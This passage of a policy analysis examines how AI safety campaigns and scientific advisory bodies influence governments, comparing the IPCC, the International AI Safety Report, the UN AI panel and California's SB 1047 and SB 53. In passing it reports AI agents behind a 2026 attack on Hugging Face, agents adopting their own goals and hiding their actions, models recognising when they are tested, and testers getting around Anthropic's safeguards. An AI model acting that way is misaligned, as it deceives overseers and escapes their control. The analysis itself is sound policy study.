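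The Machine Intelligence Research Institute plans to avoid another small march by using what Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 443* describes as an "assurance contract". People pledge to join a protest in Washington, and the organisers call on them only once 100,000 have signed up. This spares people from turning up to a small protest, but there will be no march if only 90,000 people pledge.

A bigger coalition also brings in people with other aims. Sanders has spent his career opposing the power of large companies, and a bill with a "corporate death penalty" serves both that cause and AI safety. The overlap may bring him allies on the left, but it may also make it harder for Republicans who might otherwise support a ban to co-sponsor it. Miotti took the opposite approach and assured readers that a ban would not affect defence or economic competitiveness.

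ControlAI has itself been accused of using other issues in this way. When it campaigned against deepfakes, one critic suspected that the real purpose was to slow down AI, arguing that deepfakes alone could not justify such heavy regulation. If the critic was right, the campaign came close to what Pielke calls stealth advocacy. García Martínez warns against saying different things to different parties, because politicians compare notes and lose trust in anyone whose story changes. But she recommends compromising on details that are not essential to a policy. A campaigner who wants to prevent superintelligence therefore has to decide whether a pause on all advanced AI is essential.

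Some critics doubt the message itself, however advocates deliver it. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* describes warnings of extinction as sincere, but wrong and harmful to AI safety. It argues that governments should instead prepare for pandemics, cyberattacks and other disasters that AI could make worse. But it reports that at least 11 high-level panels have recommended better preparation for pandemics since 2009, and that governments never carried out most of their recommendations. Those panels had the evidence and official standing that AI campaigners are often told to acquire.

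## Scientific assessments, advisory panels and testing institutes

Governments could ignore the scientific bodies that advise on AI, as they ignored the pandemic panels. Whether they listen depends partly on who chooses the experts, who controls the text, how long the work takes and whether the experts may recommend a policy.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who controls the text | Time needed | Advice on policy |
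|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | A bureau of scientists, from nominations | Scientists and governments together | About six years for a full assessment | Sets out options but recommends none |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair leads the writers, and governments nominate reviewers | The writers | About a year | None |
| UN panel on AI | The Secretary-General proposes a list, which the General Assembly appoints | The panel | Four months for its first report | None |
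| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The panel | No fixed timetable | Can warn the Commission about a particular model |
| Singapore Consensus | The organisers of a conference in Singapore | The writers and a steering committee | About two months after the conference | Research priorities only |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government hires them as staff | The institute, within its department | Depends on the test | Advises ministers |

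### The climate panel as a benchmark

People who design scientific bodies for AI usually start from the procedure of the IPCC, which the United Nations set up in 1988. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes that procedure. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau picks authors from them, considering expertise, region and gender. The authors settle disagreements by discussion, not by voting. If they cannot agree, they record the uncertainty in fixed terms; "likely", for example, always means a probability of at least 66 per cent. Government delegates then review the summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto any change that misstates the evidence.

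This work produces a summary that governments have already accepted, and a delegation embarrasses itself if it disputes a sentence it helped to write. Negotiators are not supposed to reopen the summary in later climate talks, which according to Bommasani gives it a "perceived binding force".

Governments can still refuse to act on a summary they have approved. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5 degrees of global warming. Two months later, at a climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked the conference from "welcoming" the report and wanted only to "note" it. The American delegation said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

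Approval also takes time. The IPCC's 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, published on 9 August, drew on papers that journals had accepted by 31 January. A six-month gap matters little in climate science, where the main trends run over decades.

The other drawback is caution. Bommasani cites critics who found that the search for consensus favours quantified, expected outcomes, because scientists can agree on those, and plays down extreme ones. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because its scientists could not agree on the size of the acceleration, although officials planning sea walls would have wanted to know about it.

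AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, as Bommasani points out, so the same procedure could remove what officials most need to hear about AI. If China and the United States both approved a sentence about loss of control, neither could easily dismiss it afterwards. But one unwilling government could delay the sentence or weaken it until it meant very little.

### Global reports that governments do not approve

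Governments do not decide the final text of either global assessment of AI. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned one of them, the International AI Safety Report, in 2023. Yoshua Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. For the 2026 edition, the team took comments from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The writers decided which comments to use. The writers included at least one prominent sceptic of short timelines, Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to change the world slowly.

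The writers may also use research that no journal has reviewed. According to Bommasani, they judge a source by its originality, impact and how openly it describes its methods and limits. They can therefore cite recent papers and company documents, but readers have to rely more on the writers' judgement than they would with the IPCC.

The report depends on the British government in practical ways. The AI Security Institute supplies part of its secretariat, and the Crown owns the copyright. An American official served on the panel of government nominees for the 2025 edition. The 2026 edition lists China among the countries that nominated someone, but not the United States.

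Governments help choose the members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI but have no say over its findings. According to the UN's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, with at most two from any country, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026. Members serve in a personal capacity and must declare their interests.

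Others had proposed giving governments more control. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested having an advisory council approve each report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote. That would have prevented any one government from blocking a report, though an outvoted government could have disowned it.

Under the rules the UN adopted, members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI need only agree roughly among themselves. The panel (2026) described its preliminary report, published in July, as a "broad consensus" in which nobody had to endorse every point. The panel produced the report only four months after its first meeting. But the report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government, so a minister who dislikes a finding can reject it without going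 back on an earlier agreement.

### The American objection

The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote, though the United States could have asked for one. At the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

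The United States asked for a vote on appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records 117 countries in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, against. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She also said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

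Taken literally, this objection is wrong, because the panel cannot regulate anything and is not allowed to recommend policies. But the Americans may have been thinking about what the panel's work could lead to. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments discuss the panel's findings, and a shared set of findings makes it easier to propose common rules.

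The United States objected before the panel had published anything, so better evidence could not have prevented the objection. It is also the country whose decisions matter most. The panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. Two Americans serve on the panel, but they speak only for themselves.

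Friendlier governments also had doubts. Britain asked the members to publish rules for how they would use evidence and handle disagreements. Ukraine abstained and said that Russia's nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Another member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, an interest that disclosure does not remove.

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The IPCC tries to meet both needs by having governments and scientists work on the summary together. The UN panel lets governments choose its members but then excludes them from its work.

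### Who cites the reports and who acts on them

Officials have mentioned both reports. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and an expert group in California cited the 2025 edition. Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the UN panel gives all countries the same evidence, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). None of this shows that a government changed any decision, and nobody appears to have published an evaluation of either report's effect on policy.

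The International AI Safety Report's influence is clearest in the UN panel's report, which cites it repeatedly and shares its "evidence dilemma", the idea that officials must act on weak evidence or risk waiting too long. The shared idea is weaker evidence of that influence because Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other. For the same reason, an official who finds a claim in both reports does not have two independent confirmations of it.

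Guterres's speech shows another limit on the panel's usefulness. The danger he put first was AI on the battlefield, including its use to select targets and its possible use in the command of nuclear weapons. The panel has no evidence to offer on this danger because the resolution that created it confines it to non-military matters.

The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary company commitments, but found little evidence about whether any of them achieve much in practice. It also acknowledged how little is known about AI's effect on jobs and about how much AI raises the risk that someone will deliberately cause a pandemic. Carol Weiss thought officials rarely base a decision directly on research. They are even less likely to do so with a report that makes no recommendations and cannot rank the options, so its influence would mostly have to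 be conceptual.

The people who present a neutral report often give advice themselves. When the panel's report came out, Guterres told governments in a speech, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). At the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, Bengio called for a "coordinated international and democratic approach" and blamed commercial and geopolitical interests for dictating the pace of AI, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. Neither man broke a rule, since the limit on advice applies to the panel's publications, but a listener could easily mistake their opinions for the panel's findings.

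### What a yearly report misses

The 2025 International AI Safety Report covers evidence up to 5 December 2024 and was published on 29 January 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were much better than those of earlier models, so Bengio added a note about them at the front.

That gap of about two months grows after publication, because officials go on using a report until the next one appears. The evidence is two months old on publication day and 14 months old a year later, just before the next edition. If companies release an important model every six weeks, the report starts one model behind and ends about ten behind.

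The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At those rates, a figure in a yearly report would be too low by these factors:

| When an official reads the report | Age of the evidence | If the length doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication day | 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
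| Six months later | 8 months | 2.2 | 4 |
| Just before the next edition | 14 months | 4 | 11.3 |

In the 2026 edition, for example, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. If that figure was two months old when it appeared, the correct figure a year after publication would be two hours on the slower trend and more than five and a half hours on the faster one. On the faster trend, a regulator who assumed that an agent could not work unsupervised for an afternoon would be wrong.

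Other findings last longer, such as the 2026 edition's finding that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes tests less reliable. A new model is unlikely to make that finding obsolete within weeks. Officials can also adjust a figure for a known trend, as in the table, but nobody can extrapolate to an event that has not happened.

The UN panel presented its preliminary report at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack, later traced to OpenAI's agents, that was probably the year's most important evidence about loss of control. The report came too early to cover it, and the next Global Dialogue is not until 2027.

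Shorter publications reduce the delay. Bengio's team issued updates to the International AI Safety Report in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for one report a year, although the first update came more than eight months after the 2025 edition. The UN panel may issue "thematic briefs" at any time. It published one on the Hugging Face attack on 21 September, 67 days after the disclosure. This was much faster than waiting until 2027, but METR's investigators had published their account almost four weeks earlier.

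### A brief and a declaration on the same day

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the conclusions of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: an AI system with the wrong goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel thought the obvious lesson was that people had neglected basic cyber security. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they are doing. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but the panel refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

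The panel wrote that the traditional way of safeguarding AI was "unravelling". If government delegates had been able to edit the text line by line, they would probably have asked for a milder word.

Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on the same day. It asks for compulsory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards and check compliance. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), leaders from Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and many other countries endorsed it, and Guterres welcomed the call and the brief together.

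The 22 governments must have agreed on the text of their declaration before the scientists' brief came out, so the published brief can't have influenced it. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, the declaration refers to the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack probably prompted both documents. The panel could still have contributed through its July report, or through a draft of the brief if officials had seen one. The drafting history of the Finnish and Norwegian text would show whether they had.

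Neither the United States nor China signed. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, said he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped that Britain would take up the work when it led the G20. Andy Burnham's idea of a G20 agreement may therefore have come from ControlAI's supporters or from Støre, since both had suggested it by the end of September.

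Members of the panel distanced themselves from campaigners that day. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports that journalists asked them about Jacob Coxon's claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer builds AI systems, which gave her a reason to calm people down, but Bengio, who had no such reason, said something similar. He thought scientists should distinguish what they know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and that shouting invites others to shout back.

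### The European Union's alerts

Unlike the other bodies in this section, the EU's scientific panel has a legal power to warn regulators about particular AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission appoints up to 60 independent experts to the panel, none of whom may work for AI providers. They can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a warning with reasons, if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or if they think that it belongs in the Act's highest-risk category and the Commission has not put it there.

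The Commission tells a board of national representatives about the alert and can then demand documents from the company, test the model, order the company to reduce the risk, or, as a last resort, take the model off the European market. The law allows the Commission to use these powers after an alert but does not require it to, so the experts can only force officials to read their warning.

No alert appears to be public yet, and the Commission could not begin enforcing its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. If the panel issues an alert, its influence should be unusually easy to trace, because researchers would have a dated document about a single model, addressed to an office with a short list of possible responses. They could compare the office's plans before and after the alert. The panel may also have influence without issuing an alert, if a company fixes a model because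 it fears one, but that influence would be as hard to observe as the farm lobby's.

### What testers tell companies and ministers

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute test models, sometimes before release, with access that companies grant voluntarily. When Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in 2023, it said that the institute would not be a regulator and would not declare any system safe.

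Testers can therefore change a product without changing a policy. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had made fixes as a result. Anthropic said that British and American government testers had found such a general way around its safeguards that it restructured part of them. These are among the best documented cases of scientific work on AI changing a decision, because there is a record of what was found, who was told and what was fixed. However, the companies wrote these accounts themselves and benefit from seeming responsive. Strengthening safeguards is also a much smaller decision than delaying or cancelling a product.

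The institute's influence on ministers is harder to see because most of its advice is private. The briefing letter that Burnham asked it to publish in November 2026 is an exception. The prime minister could have wanted it published to justify a decision he had already made, which would be symbolic use. But researchers can compare the dangers the letter describes with the four guardrails in his plan, and if earlier drafts of the plan ever become public, they can compare their dates with the letter's.

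Independent evaluators do not seem to have studied the institute's effect on government decisions. Any such study would have to account for the institute being part of a government department, which gives its staff access to decision-makers but also lets a minister decide how much of their advice the public sees.

### What scientists can agree on

Scientists find it easier to agree on what to study than on what governments should do. In May 2026 Singapore's government convened researchers, companies and officials to update a list of AI safety research priorities. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the result in July as the Singapore Consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei and Alibaba took part, as did staff from the UK institute and the EU's AI Office. The steering committee included representatives of the Future of Life Institute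 and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Rivals can sign such a list because they give up little by doing so. The writers call safety research an "area of mutual interest" and say they have not written a policy document, though they sort the priorities by policy area. On biological weapons, for example, they want studies of how much a model helps an attacker and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. On loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

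The 2026 version also has a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents. The first is "least privilege", an old computer security rule that a program should get only the access it needs. The report came out the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the UN panel later found failures in how OpenAI had isolated its network, handled credentials, monitored its agents and responded. Bengio and colleagues had already written that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies needed stronger incentives to use them.

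If that is right, a better research agenda would not have stopped the attack. The obvious way to measure the Singapore Consensus's influence is to check whether public funders or companies moved money towards its priorities, but nobody seems to have done so. Even if money did move, the people who help write the list of priorities often help spend the research budgets too, so they might have made the same choices without it.

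Bommasani wants scientists to attempt something more ambitious. He divides the work of advising governments into producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about what it shows. He thinks the International AI Safety Report does the summarising well and that nobody does the last job. His candidate is NeurIPS, the largest machine-learning conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He proposes some cheap trials:

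- a working group that meets throughout the year
- a category of papers devoted to finding agreement
- debates at the conference, with surveys of researchers' opinions before and after

He would start with technical questions that existing laws depend on. The EU's AI Act tells companies to test their riskiest models with methods that reflect "the state of the art", but scientists have not agreed what those methods are. Many rules also apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Some researchers defend such thresholds, some consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would combine them with different measures. An agreed answer to either question could directly affect what the law requires, because regulators have to use some answer even when scientists have not agreed on one.

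Bommasani expects many of his colleagues to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers, and that his questions depend mostly on expertise. His reply is convincing for the choice of tests but less so for thresholds, because where to set them depends partly on how much burden a government is willing to put on companies.

Another objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years, while others expect an important but ordinary technology. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that opponents can often agree on how to measure something. But governments commissioned the climate scientists' reports and took part in approving them. Officials have not asked NeurIPS for anything and could ignore what it produced.

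Another difficulty is that the AI industry helps fund NeurIPS, sends many of its attendees and has a place in its leadership, as Bommasani acknowledges. He thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this, as they do when the conference reviews papers and a reviewer with a conflict can step aside. But such rules would be harder to apply to a vote on how to regulate AI companies, because a large part of the conference works for those companies and would have to step aside.

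He wrote before the UN panel began work. Its forty members now have the task of recording where scientists agree and disagree. They can do this faster than 16,000 people could, but they cannot claim to speak for the field. A regular survey at NeurIPS would give them better evidence of what researchers think, even if the conference never adopted a common position.

### When governments overrule their advisers

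Ministers who reject scientific advice often don't dispute the science. The first full International AI Safety Report came out about two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025, as a shared basis for the governments meeting there. J. D. Vance's speech there put AI opportunity ahead of safety and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, but he did not say the report was wrong about the risks. The American objection to the UN panel was also about who should govern AI, not about the evidence.

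In 2008 the British government's scientific advisers on drugs, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, recommended leaving cannabis in class C, the least serious legal category. Jacqui Smith, the home secretary, rejected their advice and moved cannabis to class B, arguing that the government should err on the side of caution when there was doubt about a serious harm. Campaigners for AI regulation often make the same argument.

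The next year the council's chairman, David Nutt, publicly criticised the decision and said that alcohol did more harm than several illegal drugs. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, arguing that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Nutt believed he had only described the evidence. Several members of the council resigned in protest, and in March 2010 the government published principles for dealing with scientific advisers. Ministers could still reject advice, but promised to explain publicly why they had done so.

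## One policy question taken by both routes in California

On 29 September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill sponsored by three advocacy groups and announced that leading academics would advise him on the subject. Exactly a year later, he signed a milder bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

Both bills dealt with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The bills had the same lead author and went before the same legislature and governor, and an expert report came out between them. California is therefore the closest available comparison of the two routes, though other things also changed during that year.

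### The bill Newsom vetoed

In California an outside group can "sponsor" a bill, which usually means it helps draft the text and lobbies for it while a legislator acts as author. The sponsors of the first bill, SB 1047, were the youth organisation Encode Justice; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that organised the 2023 extinction statement.

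SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to perform a "full shutdown", according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024) adds that the developer would have had to determine that the model posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have sent their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill also required yearly independent audits and reports of serious incidents within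 72 hours, and protected whistleblowers.

Wiener had already weakened the bill in August 2024, largely at Anthropic's suggestion. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could no longer seek penalties for poor safety practices before any harm or imminent threat. A small board replaced the planned regulator. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause one.

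These changes won over some companies but not most. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* (2024) lists the Chamber of Commerce among the organisations that urged a veto. The bill had much more support among legislators. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1, according to California Compute's *SB 1047 Veto*, and the Assembly also approved the bill comfortably.

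Scientists took both sides on SB 1047. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton publicly supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, wrote an article against it.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill:

- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public a "false sense of security".
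- It applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system, without asking whether anyone was using it for something risky.
- It was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the view that a state had no role in regulating such risks. But he wanted any California law to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

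The Office of Senator Scott Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, and argued that nobody could enforce companies' voluntary commitments. The bill's sponsors promised in their joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), to keep working on AI safety legislation.

### The report he asked for

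Newsom chose three people to lead the working group. One was Li, who had opposed SB 1047 the month before. The others were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Rishi Bommasani, who later made the NeurIPS proposal, was one of the two lead writers.

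The group belongs on the scientific route by the procedural test used earlier. An official appointed its leaders, but they worked in a personal capacity, and outsiders reviewed the text. The 24 named reviewers included Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to change the world slowly. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 comments, with at least a quarter each from universities, businesses and civil society. But the leaders did not have to satisfy the critics, and acknowledged that they still disagreed with many of the comments.

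Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. They took no position on any bill. They argued for a "trust but verify" approach, mostly using historical examples. Tobacco companies had suppressed research on smoking, and oil companies had known more about climate change than they told the public. In both cases, independent checks could have given governments better evidence sooner. Bommasani and colleagues stressed that they were not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

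The report also cited figures on how little AI companies disclose. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 31 per cent for transparency about measures to reduce risk and 15 per cent for transparency about how people used their models and with what effect. The report's main recommendations were more disclosure, outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

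The final version contained more evidence of danger than the draft, because companies had released new models in the meantime. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were nearly able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

Newsom had asked for an empirical analysis, but the group summarised existing research and ran no experiments. It relied heavily on the International AI Safety Report for its account of capabilities and risks. It also argued that evidence should include simulations, historical comparisons and theoretical predictions. It pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode, an argument that supporters of SB 1047 could also have made in 2024.

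### How the second bill grew

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, before the group had finished its work, and the bill left the Senate on 28 May, according to the legislative record on BillTrack50. At that stage it was a modest bill that protected whistleblowers and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Both ideas came from SB 1047.

On 9 July, 22 days after the final report, Wiener added the bill's main provisions. Large developers would have to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and, from 2030, undergo yearly independent audits. He presented the expanded bill as applying the working group's recommendations. Its sponsors were Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had both sponsored SB 1047, and a newer group called the Secure AI Project.

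In early September legislators removed the audits from the bill. Anthropic endorsed it a few days later, though industry trade groups still opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect in January 2026.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Expert report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Attorney general could sue over serious harm or an imminent threat | No new liability proposed | Fines for breaking the act's own rules |
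| Release and shutdown | No release at unreasonable risk; ability to shut a model down | No such rule proposed | Neither |
| Audits | Yearly independent audit | Calls outside assessment essential; wants legal protection for outside researchers | No audit required; companies describe how they use outside assessors |
| Transparency | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Disclose data sources, safety, security, testing and effects of use | Publish a safety plan, follow it and report on each new model |
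| Incident reports | Developers report within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users, narrow at first | Developers report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; the public may also report |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and contractors | Protection, possibly including contractors | Protects employees responsible for safety risks |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Computing power only as a first filter; caution about company size | 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |

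Most of what SB 53 requires was already in SB 1047. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summarised that bill's safeguards as mostly having a policy, saying what it was and then following it, which also describes the main duty in SB 53. The newer bill also left out recommendations from the report that SB 1047 had not contained, which makes the two bills more alike. Of the five areas where the report said companies should disclose more, SB 53 covers safety, security and testing, which were the concerns of SB 1047, but does little about the sources of training data or the effects of use. (California had passed a separate law on training data in 2024.) SB 53 also contains no legal protection for outside researchers.

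A few details of SB 53 seem to come from the report. The law lets members of the public report incidents, as Bommasani and colleagues had recommended, whereas SB 1047 relied on developers to report them. Bommasani and colleagues also advised the state to begin with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, to keep officials from being overwhelmed. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It is doubtful whether the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would qualify.

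The threshold goes against the report's advice. Bommasani and colleagues warned that a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. They accepted that exempting small businesses made sense if the aim was to protect start-ups. The legislature evidently had that aim, since it wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies.

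### Whole sentences from the report

The report's influence is clearest in the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The Legislature praises the working group by name in one finding and repeats the group's principles almost word for word in the next few, which is strong evidence that legislators used the report.

The California Legislature left "third-party evaluations" out of one of the sentences it copied from the report. The original sentence named three ways of making companies more open: "Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing". The simplest explanation is that someone shortened the sentence when the audits came out of the bill, but only the earlier drafts could confirm that.

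Another finding describes catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The California report contains the same categories and examples, taken from Bengio's International AI Safety Report. This seems to be one of the clearest traces of Bengio's report in any law. However, findings only give a legislature's reasons for acting, and companies do not have to obey them. Legislators could have copied these sentences to justify duties they already wanted in 2024.

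### Why Newsom signed the second bill

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) gives the report much of the credit, describing the law as building on the group's recommendations. It includes a joint statement from the group's three leaders welcoming the law. Li's name was especially useful because nobody could dismiss her as a campaigner for SB 1047. By this account, the report gave SB 53 the scientific legitimacy that SB 1047 had lacked.

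But Newsom had commissioned the report, so he had a reason to credit it whatever had persuaded him. He may simply have been willing to sign a weaker bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 "a stricter version of the new law", and the table supports that description. SB 53 does not let the attorney general sue over a catastrophe itself, and it does not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

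Newsom's reasons for the veto also favour this second explanation. SB 53 still covers only the largest models and applies whether or not people use them for anything risky. If those objections had been decisive in 2024, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. Of his three reasons, only the lack of scientific backing no longer applied. He may have changed his mind about the other two, but it seems more likely that they mattered less to him than the burden on companies.

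It is hard to tell whether the report had influence because it was seen as legitimate or because it was lenient, since it mostly recommended things that companies could easily accept. The best evidence comes from two points that were harder for them to accept. The report called outside assessment essential, but the legislature did not require audits, which companies disliked. The report also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, but the legislature chose a revenue threshold, which spares smaller developers. The audits are an imperfect test because Bommasani and colleagues had not explicitly asked for a yearly audit. Even so, the report's authority was not enough to get the measures that would have cost companies most into law.

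Leniency cannot explain everything, though. Three weeks after the final report, Wiener made the bill much more demanding than the modest version that the Senate had passed in May. He could have kept that version if he had only wanted a bill that Newsom would sign. The report probably allowed him to bring back duties that would otherwise have reminded everyone of the veto. It may therefore have let him ask for more, while bargaining with companies and the governor's office determined how much of it he got. Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation", which suggests that they bargained directly.

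A third explanation, compatible with the other two, is that the advocates brought about the report itself. Newsom announced his advisers at the same time as the veto, according to California Compute, and he wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about the threats. Bommasani and colleagues included a section on what had changed since the veto. Newsom might have commissioned a study anyway, since in 2023 he had ordered state agencies to analyse the risks of generative AI. But without a bill to respond to, he would have had little reason to ask for advice on frontier models that month.

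If this is right, the campaigners had influence through a bill that failed. They created the demand for the report, and the bill's text supplied most of the duties that the report later helped to justify. Measuring preference attainment would largely miss the demand they created, because it would only compare SB 53 with what they had wanted. Newsom may have wanted the report mainly to make the veto easier to accept or to put off a decision. Either way, requesting it made it harder for him to raise the same objection again.

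Three other changes could have led to the same law:

- The evidence of risk grew. The California Legislature cited both the report and testimony at its own hearings for advances in what models could do.
- Complying became cheaper. The major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law that required one asked less of them than it would have a few years before.
- Washington threatened to stop states from regulating AI. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) presented the expert report as a response to a proposed ten-year ban on such laws. Newsom, an opponent of President Trump, had more to gain from signing an AI law in 2025 than in 2024.

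The governor's files would be the best evidence of how much difference the report made. If his staff told Wiener in the spring that Newsom would accept published safety plans, the report mattered less than its supporters believe, but if they refused until 17 June and then agreed, it mattered a great deal. Letters about the audit clause would show who wanted it removed and whether anyone used the report to defend it. None of these papers appear to be public.

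### New York's version

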